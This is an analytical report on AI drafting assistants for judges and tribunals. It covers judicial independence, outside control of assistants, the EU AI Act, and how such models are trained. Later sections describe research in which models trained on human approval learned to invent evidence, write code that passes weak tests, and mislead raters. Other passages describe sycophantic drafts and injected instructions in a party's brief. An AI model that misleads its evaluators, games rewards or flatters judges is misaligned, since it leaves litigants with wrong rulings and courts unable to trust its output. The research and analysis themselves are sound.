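The companion study *Explaining Judicial Assistants' Influence on Adjudication* (Mascini and Holvast, 2020) found no link between assistants' influence and either time pressure or case complexity, which complicates the idea that rushed judges depend more on drafts. Influence depended more on how risky judges thought it was to involve assistants. But the study did not test anything like a court where staff have four minutes per file.

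### How an AI assistant differs from a clerk

The Los Angeles court evaluates its AI drafting tool by the standards it applies to law clerks. Those standards are reasonable for judging the quality of a memo, but judges have ways of controlling their clerks that they may not have with an AI system.

An American judge interviews her clerks, tells them what she wants and can dismiss them. Most clerks on the highest courts leave after a year, which Holvast describes as a check on their power. The court, not the judge, usually chooses an AI system, and the developer decides how it behaves. Dutch judges mostly do not choose their assistants either, so this alone does not rule out AI. But Dutch assistants take an oath, owe a duty of confidentiality and work for the court. An AI system is more like a registry lawyer than a personal clerk, except that a private company trains it and can replace it.

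Replacement matters because judges learn whom to trust. Goodwin relied on a clerk's reading of a past case if the matter was simple and the clerk had worked for him long enough. If the case was important, he asked the clerk to bring it to him, and said he could tell from five minutes' reading whether he agreed. A judge can learn an AI system's weaknesses in the same way, but an update may remove some and introduce others without her noticing.

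A judge can question a clerk and invite objections. Goodwin said that every clerk argued with him about at least one case, and he invited them to pound his desk. In one personal injury case, he was inclined to rule for the company until a clerk told him that another judge's draft misread California's time limit for bringing a claim. The next day he wrote to his colleagues that there might be a disputed fact to resolve. Like her objection, a good AI counterargument would come after the judge had formed a view and would identify a specific error.

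AI systems can also answer questions, and they can log every search, which few clerks would do. But a sycophantic model may drop a sound objection when the judge pushes back. Its explanation for leaving out a document may also be plausible but not the real reason.

Clerks are not always frank either. One of Goodwin's clerks left out an argument because she expected to be "fighting an uphill battle" with the judges. Wasby suggests that clerks may write what they think their judge wants, much as a sycophantic model does. However, a clerk chooses which cases are worth an argument, and the judge learns something from her choice that an assistant's routine objections would not reveal.

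Delegation has limits even with human staff, and losing parties have challenged arbitrators' awards, arguing that an assistant wrote too much of them.

### One model serving many courts

An AI model may work for hundreds of judges at once, so its mistakes can spread much further than a clerk's.

Judges already disagree about whether even three of them should share a memo. Mark Herrmann, writing in Above the Law, recalls that when he was a clerk in 1983, some federal appeals courts had one clerk write a bench memo for all three judges, while in others each judge's own clerk wrote one. He objects to sharing because all three judges may lean towards the same result before the hearing, which leaves the lawyers little chance to change their minds. Three clerks working separately might recommend three different results. In his example, each clerk would have to write seven separate memos a month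 instead of about two shared ones, leaving less time for each memo.

A court could easily use AI to write a separate memo for each judge. But if the memos all came from the same model, they would probably contain many of the same mistakes, so the judges would not be getting independent opinions.

Sharing a model doesn't necessarily increase the average number of mistakes. Suppose each of 100 courts has its own clerk, and each clerk has a 5% chance of misunderstanding who bears the risk of a missing inventory. About five courts will get the rule wrong, and the conflict between their decisions and those of the other 95 will draw attention to the problem. If all 100 courts instead use one model with the same 5% chance of error, they will usually all be right, but one time in 20 they will all be wrong, with no conflicting decisions to draw attention to the mistake.

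Appeals would normally catch such a mistake, but they may not if the appeal judges use the same model. Imagine that 50 tenants lose because of the same legal error and all appeal. If the appeals court's assistant has an independent 5% chance of making that error in each case, it would repeat it in about two or three. If it uses the same model as the trial court's assistant, it might repeat the error in 40. The appeal judges could still notice the error themselves, but their assistant's output would support the trial court's ruling. This could happen soon, since Learned Hand, the company behind the Los Angeles tool, already sells to both trial courts and a state supreme court.

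A shared political leaning would be equally hard to detect. The 4% difference that Bonica and colleagues found is small, and conservative justices' clerks may partly offset those of liberal justices. There would be no such offset if one model pushed every judge 4% in the same direction.

Defenders of AI reply that clerks are not independent of one another either. They attend similar law schools, read the same textbooks and often want the same careers. Bonica and colleagues note that Supreme Court justices typically hire recent top graduates of the most elite law schools. The summer memos show how similar training and incentives can affect the advice a whole court receives. New clerks were all cautious at the same time, so people with good cases probably lost their chance of a hearing.

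Clerks share some of their errors, but not all. Even Supreme Court clerks differ in their politics, as their donations show. Clerks also criticise one another's work. In Goodwin's court, clerks in other chambers often disagreed with a shared memo and wrote a long response for their own judge. Two copies of one model are less likely to criticise each other's work usefully, because a fact that one copy overlooked may also look unimportant to the other.

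An appeals court could reduce the risk by using a different model from the trial courts below it. Models from different companies may still share mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text. The court could test this by giving both models old files with known errors and counting how many both miss. If the overlap is large, the appeal judges would be safer having a human clerk read the trial file before anyone sees the AI's memo.

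## Whether a machine's proposed outcome threatens judicial independence

Judicial independence is the principle that a judge decides free of influence from others, including others within the court. People who think AI drafts threaten it usually worry about either delegation, where the judge signs a decision she didn't really make, or outside control, where she makes the decision but whoever controls the assistant steers her towards it. When one model prepares both the trial judge's draft and the appeal judge's memo, a company that neither judge has dealt with may have influenced both rulings.

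Delegation by judges and outside influence may need separate remedies. A judge who studies every draft closely has not delegated the decision, but a ministry may have written the assistant's instructions. A court could also build and run its own assistant without outsiders, and its judges could still sign the drafts unread.

### Where the principle comes from

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary* (1985), which is mainly for governments, requires judges to decide on the facts and the law, without improper influence "from any quarter or for any reason". *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct 2002*, which a group of senior judges drew up, is for judges themselves. It requires a judge to act on her own assessment of the facts. She must be free of influence from the government and the legislature, and must appear so to a reasonable observer. She must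 also be independent of her colleagues in any decision that is hers alone to make.

Litigants have a matching right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, under Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Writing as the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, Satterthwaite (2025) considers in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that this right requires a human judge. The article *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") interprets both treaties the same way, but proposes making the requirement explicit because neither treaty mentions it.

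A right to a human judge does little to settle this question, because a drafting assistant leaves the judge in place. Satterthwaite's more useful point is that tools that only assist a judge are extremely difficult to separate from tools that interfere with her decision.

The Bangalore Principles apply to anyone who exercises judicial power, whatever her title, so they should cover most tribunal members. But an official who makes the first decision on a benefits claim usually works for a ministry and applies its policies, so she can't claim a judge's independence from it. She may still have a duty to consider the evidence herself.

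### Judges who copied a party's draft

Courts had to deal with borrowed reasons long before language models, because some judges copied theirs from the winning side.

The US Supreme Court considered the practice in *Anderson v Bessemer City* (1985), a sex-discrimination case. The trial judge sent the parties a short memorandum saying that the claimant had won and why. He then asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings, let the city object, and issued findings that relied heavily on the draft. The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy findings word for word, but it treated these findings as the judge's own because it saw no reason to doubt that they were his considered conclusions.

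The Supreme Court of Canada faced more extensive copying in *Cojocaru* (2013), a claim for a child who had suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge had taken 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost verbatim from the claimants' submissions. The Supreme Court held that copying alone does not invalidate a decision. It presumed that the judge had done his job, so the losing side had to show that a reasonable person would think he had failed to consider the issues and decide them independently. He had rejected some of the claimants' arguments, which suggested that he had decided the case for himself. The Supreme Court still overturned most of his findings of liability, on the ordinary ground that they were wrong.

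In the English case *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), about 94% of the words in a judgment came from the winning side's closing submissions. The Court of Appeal strongly disapproved, and one of its judges remarked that information technology had made such copying "seductively easy". But the court let the decision stand because the passages the trial judge had added showed he had considered the losing side's main arguments.

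The test in these cases is whether the adjudicator considered the issues herself and reached her own conclusion, and who wrote the words doesn't settle that. Courts begin by assuming that she decided for herself, then look in the text for signs that she did not.

Those signs are much less informative when a language model writes the text. In 2013, a paragraph that dealt with the losing side's best point was decent evidence that a judge had thought about that point, but an AI assistant writes such paragraphs routinely. A draft in the deposit case might explain why the tenant's apology amounts to an admission even though the apology does not mention the carpet, and the adjudicator could sign the draft without having noticed the difficulty. By the standard of *Crinion*, almost any competent AI draft would look like the work of an attentive judge.

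AI drafting also differs from the copying cases in one way that favours it and one that counts against it. A party's draft is partisan, whereas an assistant should have no side. But the losing party in *Crinion* had seen and argued against the submissions that the judge later copied, while no party can argue against an AI draft that only the judge sees.

### Assistants who wrote for arbitrators

*The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) recalls a South African case in which Milo was the assistant. In 1999, as a trainee lawyer, he wrote the first draft of an arbitration award, following the arbitrator's views and directions. The arbitrator restructured and edited it. When the losing company saw from the fee note who had written the first draft, it asked the courts to review the award. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would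 do substantive work. It said the question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

That assistant knew the arbitrator's view before starting to write. In *P v Q* (2017), the English High Court considered help at an earlier stage. The chairman of a tribunal had meant to ask his secretary for a reaction to a letter from one of the parties, but sent the email to a paralegal on that party's side. The court rejected a claim that the other two arbitrators should be removed for delegating too much to the secretary. The judge thought it best practice not to ask a secretary for views on the merits, but held that an arbitrator who does so has not failed in his duty if he still makes up his own mind. The same reasoning would presumably apply to an arbitrator who reads an AI system's recommended outcome.

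The largest dispute of this kind followed the Yukos awards of 2014, in which three arbitrators ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to shareholders of a former oil company. The arbitrators' assistant had billed about 3,000 hours, more than any of them, and Russia's linguistic expert concluded that the assistant had probably written most of the key sections. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected Russia's objection in 2020 because the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the text, regardless of who drafted it. The Dutch Supreme Court left that part of the ruling in place in 2021. Even if an analysis of writing style identifies who wrote a passage, it can't show whether the arbitrators agreed with what it says before they read it or only afterwards.

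Courts sometimes find that an arbitrator has relied too heavily on AI. Milo reports that a Quebec court set aside an award after concluding from invented authorities that the arbitrator had in effect left the decision to an AI tool.

These cases are weaker precedents for public courts, because parties to an arbitration can agree on how much help the arbitrator may have. The tenant in the deposit case has no such choice if the law sends her claim to a court that uses AI.

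### The one who decides must hear

The US Supreme Court's *Morgan* cases concern an official rather than a judge, and deal most directly with how much of the file a decision-maker must consider. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for livestock traders at the Kansas City stockyards. The traders complained that he had not heard or read the evidence.

In 1936 the Court ruled that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the Secretary had to consider the evidence and the arguments. Subordinates could still take, sift and analyse the evidence for him. In 1938 the Court struck down his order because he had adopted findings prepared by the officials who had argued the case against the traders, and the traders had no fair chance to answer the government's claims. But in 1941, in a later round of the dispute, it said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary in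 court about how he reached his decision, just as nobody may question a judge in that way.

The *Morgan* rule therefore clearly permits an AI summary, provided that the adjudicator then considers its contents. It is doubtful that four minutes with a 55-page default file is enough to do so, with or without AI. The 1941 ruling makes this duty hard to enforce, as do the UN principles, which protect judges from having to testify about their deliberations. This secrecy protects judges from pressure, but it also conceals whether they have delegated their decisions.

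### Two rulings on invented precedents

In July 2026, two courts had to decide what should happen to a ruling that contained material an AI had probably invented.

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, began with a divorced father who wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper one. A temporary judge ruled against him. The father's lawyers then found a series of errors in one of that judge's judgments. Some real cases had the wrong references, some quotations combined passages from different cases, and one case, cited in five paragraphs, did not exist. The lawyers on both sides agreed that the errors had not come from counsel.

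All three appeal judges upheld the order keeping the children at their school. Two thought it correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case. She made no finding that the judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found that he had infringed the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court. She reconsidered the order herself using real authorities and referred the judge to the body that disciplines lawyers.

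She applies the test from the copying cases to a machine. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out that her remarks do not bind other courts and explains why a litigant would struggle to use them. South African law presumes that judges honour their oath, and a litigant needs strong evidence to rebut that presumption, but the drafting process is confidential. In *FJL v TGO*, even a list of undisputed errors did not prove that the judge had used AI, let alone that AI had decided the case.

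India's Supreme Court avoided the problem of proof in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), which arose from a bank's attempt to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. The tribunal had relied on six authorities. Three did not exist, and the other three were real cases to which it had attributed invented paragraphs. The bank said that its lawyers had cited none of them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal then listed all six in its judgment without noticing anything wrong.

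The Supreme Court set aside both decisions. It held that a ruling that relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they made no difference to the result. The court expressed no view on who should win and sent the case back, nearly two years after the tribunal's original order.

The Indian rule is easy to apply, because anyone can look up a citation, and it gives judges a strong reason to check, but it is a poor test of delegation. Suppose an adjudicator works through the deposit file for an hour, correctly orders the landlord to repay 1,500, and misses one fake citation. A court following the Indian rule would set her decision aside, and the tenant would have to wait for a new one. Yet the rule would not catch an adjudicator who signs an unread draft whose citations are all real. As models invent fewer cases, courts will also lose the main clue that exposed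 the problem in India, South Africa and Quebec, even if judges are delegating more.

### Who controls the assistant

An assistant's proposals depend on several things that different people may control:

| What someone can change | Who might control it | How it could affect deposit cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | After an update, drafts more often treat a vague apology as an admission |
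| The standing instructions that accompany every file | The vendor, a ministry or the court | Drafts mention ordinary wear only if the tenant raises it |
| The past decisions the assistant can search | A vendor, a legal publisher or a ministry | Searches miss a line of cases that favours tenants |
| The contract | Whoever pays for the tool | The court keeps a tool it distrusts because it would lose its data by leaving |

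None of these changes would introduce a false sentence into a draft, so a judge could check every citation and notice nothing.

A ministry is the most worrying body to control the assistant, because the government is a party to so many cases. It prosecutes crimes, collects taxes and defends refusals of benefits and asylum. If the interior ministry wrote the instructions for an assistant that drafts decisions in asylum appeals, one party to each appeal would be privately briefing the judge. Even if the ministry behaved perfectly, a reasonable observer would doubt the tribunal's independence, and the Bangalore Principles require judges to appear independent as well as to be so. The ministry may legitimately instruct an assistant that helps its own officials make the first decision, but the tribunal that reviews those decisions needs a separate assistant.

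Vendors have subtler interests. A company might sell software both to courts and to the debt buyers or large landlords who appear in them. It also wants the court to renew its contract, and a court may judge the tool by how many drafts its judges accept unchanged. That would give the company a commercial motive to make the tool sycophantic, so that it writes what judges already think. Satterthwaite also warns that a court system may become dependent on a vendor and have to keep paying a licence fee or lose access to its own data.

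Control by the court is better but does not remove the problem. If a court's president instructed the assistant to propose 450 for every stained carpet, she would be telling her colleagues how to exercise their discretion. Many courts issue guidelines that do something similar. But parties can read a published guideline and argue that it should not apply to them, which they can't do with a hidden instruction.

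Judges have always relied on outsiders. Textbook writers and legal publishers influence what judges take the law to be, and nobody calls that a threat to independence. The comparison with an AI assistant is fair, but a textbook has a named author, both parties can read the same page, and its text doesn't change between the hearing and the judgment. A court could give its assistant most of these features by publishing the standing instructions, fixing the model version, and testing each update before any judge uses it.

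The test for outside control could then be whether anyone with a stake in the cases, or anyone the court cannot overrule, can change what the assistant proposes without the court knowing. South Africa's judges seem to want a system that would pass that test. According to Opperman's judgment, they resolved at a 2026 conference that the judiciary should keep ownership of, and authority over, the development, purchase and use of its AI systems. Satterthwaite also wants the judicial branch to be responsible for adopting any innovation that might affect judges' decisions.

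But few courts could train a competitive model themselves. Even the company behind the Los Angeles drafting tool uses other companies' models. A court could download a model whose weights are public and run it on its own computers, so that nobody else could alter it. The model would still have whatever leanings its developer had trained into it, and the court would have to find and correct later faults itself.

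### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if a court is meant to use it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular set of facts. The same applies to similar systems for arbitration and other dispute resolution. All four of the behaviours considered here would normally fall within this category. The Act exempts some narrower tasks, such as improving work that a person has already completed. That exemption would probably cover an assistant that corrects the grammar of finished reasons, but not one that supplies the reasons when given only "repay 600".

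The company that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern the data used to train it, document how it works, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The system must keep logs. People must be able to oversee it, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being free to disregard its output. The court that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it, and must tell individuals when the system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

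These duties deal with delegation better than with outside control. Under the Act's preamble, a human must make the final decision, but the Act has no rule on whether the judge should see a recommended outcome before forming a view. Providers of systems in this category generally assess their own compliance without an outside examiner. The Act also does not stop a ministry from supplying the assistant, so to object, a court would have to rely on constitutional law or the right to an independent tribunal.

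Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems like these.

### Whether the parties should see the draft

Official guidance differs on whether judges should tell the parties that they used AI, according to a comparison by the law firm Webber Wentzel. In England and Wales, judges are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, and New Zealand's guidance tells judges that they need not disclose using a chatbot. Under the Council of Europe's guidelines of December 2025, however, parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling AI helped to produce. South Africa's draft policy, still unpublished when the firm wrote, would reportedly require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI and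 name the tool. The firm knew of no binding rule anywhere that requires judges to disclose AI use, though the EU AI Act's duty to inform individuals will come close to one when it applies.

The case for disclosure is strongest when the assistant adds something to the file. Suppose it cites a decision holding that an apology counts as an admission only if it names the damage, and neither side has mentioned that decision. Under the ordinary right to be heard, the landlord should have a chance to argue that his case is different before the decision costs him 900.

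Disclosing the proposed outcome is harder to justify. The parties could catch mistakes in it, but disclosure could also put pressure on the judge. If the assistant proposed 1,500 and the judge ordered 600, the tenant would quote the draft on appeal. A judge who expected this might find it safer to sign the draft. Satterthwaite reports a similar fear at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, that judges might use their reasons to explain why they departed from the system's answer instead of why they decided as they did. She also relays the UN Secretary-General's warning that judges could face reprisals for departing from recommendations. A ministry that could see how often each judge rejected the drafts could use that record to choose which judges to pressure.

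A sensible compromise would be for the court to show the parties the summary, the list of issues and any new authority before the judge decides. Unless the judge adopts the proposed outcome as a tentative ruling, the court could keep it confidential, as many courts do with a clerk's memo. The court would have to keep a copy in case someone later had grounds to allege that the judge had delegated the decision, and deny the government routine access to it.

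Public opinion is unlikely to force judges to review drafts carefully. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about bail, criminal sentences and arbitration. Some of the decisions came from a person alone, some from an algorithm alone, and some from a person who had first seen what the algorithm recommended. People generally see decisions by machines alone as less fair than those by humans. Adding a human reviewer with the final say closed that gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

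According to a seminar abstract of an earlier version (ACLE, 2025), the researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, and even a brief review fully closed the gap. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight may make a flawed process seem legitimate. The participants were assessing other people's cases, and a tenant who had just lost her deposit might care more about how long the judge spent on hers.

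Henning and Langenbach (2024) found in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer, whether a human or a machine had made them. Sufficiently individual reasons helped machthe machine decisions more than the human ones and largely closed the gap in perceived fairness. Language models can produce such reasons with little effort, so a court could win public confidence by having judges quickly sign fluent drafts, and face no public pressure to do better.

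### The tests applied to each behaviour

**Recommending one outcome** is not in itself delegation. Under *P v Q*, an adjudicator may receive an opinion on the merits and still exercise her own judgment. But it is hard to show that she did, because an unchanged draft looks the same whether she spent an hour on it or signed it unread. Recommending an outcome also gives the most power to whoever controls the assistant, since one altered instruction could change the proposed result in thousands of cases.

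Competing drafts make it clearer that the adjudicator chose, because the assistant has not told her which one to sign, but they don't show that she thought about her choice. A note she wrote herself on why she rejected the other draft would help. Someone who wanted to influence her could do so only through the selection or quality of the drafts. For example, telling the assistant to omit the "repay 1,500" draft whenever the file contains an apology would be as effective as a recommendation and harder to notice.

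Counterarguments are safest when they respond to a view the adjudicator has already stated, since her statement is some evidence that she considered the case. If she changes her mind, her reasons should identify the fact or rule that persuaded her, so that an appeal court can check it. Outside control of the assistant would show up as uneven effort. For example, the assistant might challenge orders against landlords vigorously but orders against tenants only feebly. Each objection could be accurate, so the court would find the pattern only by comparing many cases.

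**Decide-first working**, in which the adjudicator decides before the assistant drafts, has the best support in the case law. The judge in *Anderson* had announced the result and his reasons before the claimant's lawyer drafted the findings, and the South African arbitrator had given his assistant his views before the assistant wrote the award. An adjudicator who first records her result with short reasons creates the same kind of evidence that she decided first, and the record is dated. Recording only the result, such as "repay 600", gives much weaker evidence.

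Her note would not protect her if someone outside the court controlled the summary she read before writing it. The court therefore needs control over the summary as much as over the draft, even when the assistant never proposes an outcome.

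## How the behaviour could be trained

A court that wants an assistant to argue both sides, or to hold back until the judge has decided, has to get that behaviour into a model that a company built for general use. It first needs a written description of the behaviour, so that developers know what to train for and the court can tell when the assistant departs from it.

### What the published specifications cover

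Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the Los Angeles tool uses, both publish long documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic also uses its document, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), to produce synthetic training data and to rank the model's responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026).

According to an outside summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic wants Claude to be well calibrated and to avoid manipulation and "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to escape controversy. So if a judge has written "repay 600" and the apology doesn't support that figure, the assistant should tell her plainly. The commentary *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* says Anthropic's honesty rules don't cover "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate, so a model could argue against the judge's view even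 if its own analysis supported her. But Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so a court can't assume that a model built for legal work would follow it.

OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) gives more detailed rules on balance. A model must not steer users towards its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. When a question has several serious answers, the model should present the strongest arguments for each, giving each answer space in proportion to its support. When there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly. It should argue for one side if the user asks, and should not change its position just to agree with the user's stated opinion. These rules would support competing drafts in an open case, one draft in a clear case, and counterarguments on request.

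OpenAI also wants to protect users' own reasoning. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the model to a high-integrity human assistant and says it should help people make their own best decisions. In one Model Spec example, a user is unsure about a relationship. The assistant suggests thinking back to when things started to change in the approved reply, and says the relationship is over in the rejected one. A judge might welcome the same restraint in a close case, but she might also have asked for a draft because she has forty more files to read.

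OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Both updates dealt largely with teenage users, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, but the second also clarified how models should handle false premises. This clarification should help with invented holdings like the one Ho and Martin gave a model.

A court would still have a lot to settle. OpenAI gives separate advice on factual questions, matters of taste and moral questions. What the tenant meant by "the mess" is a factual question that the evidence may never answer, while the law leaves the deduction for wear to the adjudicator's discretion, within limits. The rules on balance also govern what an answer contains but not when the assistant gives it, and the adjudicator can decide first only if the assistant waits.

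When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks its own rules highest, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. In a court tool, the vendor is normally the developer and the judge is the user. Under this ranking, if the vendor tells the model to propose a result in every file and the judge asks it to wait, the model should obey the vendor.

A developer can also turn off the model's default objectivity. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover tools that other companies build with its models, so a court should write or approve the vendor's standing instructions itself.

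The ranking helps more against the parties. Text inside an uploaded document has no authority by default, so the model should ignore an instruction in the landlord's brief to recommend in his favour.

### Instructions, examples and rewards

The easiest way to set the behaviour is to include an instruction with every file, such as "Do not suggest a result until the adjudicator has recorded one." A court can write this in an afternoon, publish it, and change it the next day. But models don't always follow such instructions, as the investment assistant ExtendAI and the model in the trial with 70 doctors showed. Ordinary software can enforce some rules more reliably, for example by locking the drafting function until the judge enters a result and withholding that result from the model run that analyses the evidence.

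Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples, in this case files paired with the help the court wants. The behaviour then depends less on the wording of an instruction. The main work is preparing the examples. To train the model to write competing drafts, someone has to write or correct two good decisions for each file, and an ordinary past case supplies only one. Cases with a dissenting judge or a successful appeal supply two reasoned answers to the same dispute, but they are unusual.

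A fine-tuned model may imitate the form of the examples without the thinking behind them. After seeing a thousand drafts that end with an objection, it will end its own drafts with one, but the objection may be trivial. The court also has to repeat the fine-tuning when the vendor replaces the underlying model.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many drafts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. The court needs a great many reliable scores, but nobody has to write an ideal draft. Training a small model can take fairly little computing. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) re-ran an experiment of this kind on questions about short stories, and each run took eight A100 processors about three days. Case files are often much longer than those stories, and longer texts need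 more computing. Reinforcement learning fails when the scores measure something other than what the court wants, because the model learns to produce whatever scores highly.

None of these methods guarantees the behaviour in the specification. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models fall short of its own specification: training lags behind changes to the document, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, cannot cover every situation, and can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons. The last is a particular problem for courts. A model might learn to write balanced memos about deposits because raters liked a two-column layout. It could then write an asylum memo in the same layout but fill both columns with points for the government.

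### How approval can reward a wrong draft

The obvious people to score drafts are the adjudicators who use them. Training on their ratings is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and would work like this:

1. Adjudicators compare pairs of drafts and choose the one they would rather sign.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, because asking an adjudicator about every draft would take too long.
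3. The drafting model writes new drafts, and training makes those with high predicted approval more likely.
4. If a mistaken draft looks right in the time adjudicators have, it earns as much as a correct one. Anything that makes mistakes harder to notice earns more.

Nobody has to intend this. Suppose that a panel of experienced judges, with no time limit, has concluded that the landlord did not prove who burned the worktop. Busy adjudicators then rate two drafts on that point:

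| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The landlord repays the 600 | The landlord keeps the 600 |
| Main reason | The photograph does not show when the burn happened, and the landlord has to prove that she caused it | The photograph clearly shows the burn, and the tenant has no proof that it was there before |
| Average approval out of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Correct, according to the panel | Yes | No |

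Draft B wrongly requires the tenant to disprove the damage, but it is tidy and confidently written. Training on approval would make the model write more drafts like B. If the developer added a bonus of more than two points for agreeing with the panel, Draft A would score higher. But the developer can't add that bonus on files that no panel has examined, so the court would have to hope that the model applied what it had learned from the files that panels had examined.

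Approval also rewards agreement, since an adjudicator who already thinks the tenant careless will probably prefer Draft B.

Recchia and colleagues describe a research set-up called open consultancy that trains a model in almost exactly this way. The model picks one of two answers and justifies it, and its reward depends on how likely an evaluator thinks that answer is to be correct. A vendor would be doing much the same if it trained its tool on how often judges sign drafts unchanged.

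### An early demonstration and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens under ordinary training. They trained small models to answer two-choice questions about long stories and to write computer programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes to judge each program.

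| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs that people accepted: before / after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. People misjudged 58.5% of the answers from models trained with the task-specific reward, which is worse than random guessing.

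Wen and colleagues found that the story model had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programming model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually tried. A drafting assistant could similarly learn which citations judges tend to open and be careful only with those.

However, Chandna and colleagues found serious problems in the experiment's code. The story model usually received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

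They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They conclude that the missing text caused the original result. But when they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing and the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the change of model or the added reasoning may have mattered too. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups, and without human evaluators.

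The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said shortened inputs are common in training software. They had also withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much well-run training leads a model to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' feedback, which they distinguish from the ratings of paid annotators. A court tool that learned from working judges' edits and approvals would be learning from user feedback, the riskier of the two.

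In many courts, adjudicators have little time to read the file. An adjudicator who rates a draft after four minutes with a 55-page file can judge it little better than a reward model that was not given the story. A court should therefore collect ratings only from people who have worked through the file, and preferably decided the case, before they see the draft.

Even careful raters may become less useful as models improve. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which people who chatted with a model answered more questions correctly than people or the model did alone. They think this was partly because the people knew things the model did not. On factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, so cross-examining it probably doesn't explain the better results. Judges still know things that a model may not, such as how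 a witness behaved, but their advantage in legal knowledge is probably shrinking.

### Other things to reward

The closest public example of a model trained for this role seems to be the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, but it proposes a single outcome. No one appears to have published a test of a model trained to give adjudicators competing drafts, object to their views, or wait for their decisions. The alternatives below are proposals, except for debate, for which this report cites training experiments.

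The developer could score the adjudicator's decision instead of the draft. The adjudicator would use the assistant on a closed file for which a panel had established the right answer, and the model would earn a point if her decision matched it. This method suits competing drafts and counterarguments, which contain no single answer to mark.

Scoring decisions requires an adjudicator to work through a whole file for each score, so developers would look for a cheaper substitute for her. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues used a substitute that approved any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between the evaluators themselves, yet the model trained on it became better at misleading people. Scoring decisions also ignores how the model influenced the adjudicator. It would reward flattery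 that led her to the right answer, and the same flattery would work on files where the model was wrong.

Adjudicators could rate a draft after they learn what followed from it. If the missing inventory turned up and showed a burn on the worktop, an adjudicator who had liked Draft B would lower her rating. But such discoveries are rare, and Draft A would then lose marks for a result that was right on the evidence.

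Appeals are an unreliable measure of whether an order was correct. If losing parties appeal 30 of 1,000 orders and the developer counts the other 970 as correct, the model earns a reward whenever the losing party doesn't appeal, and it could learn to write reasons that discourage appeals. It would be more practical to have judges rate a tentative ruling just after the hearing, when the losing side has had its best chance to find any mistakes. The judges would have to wait only days or weeks.

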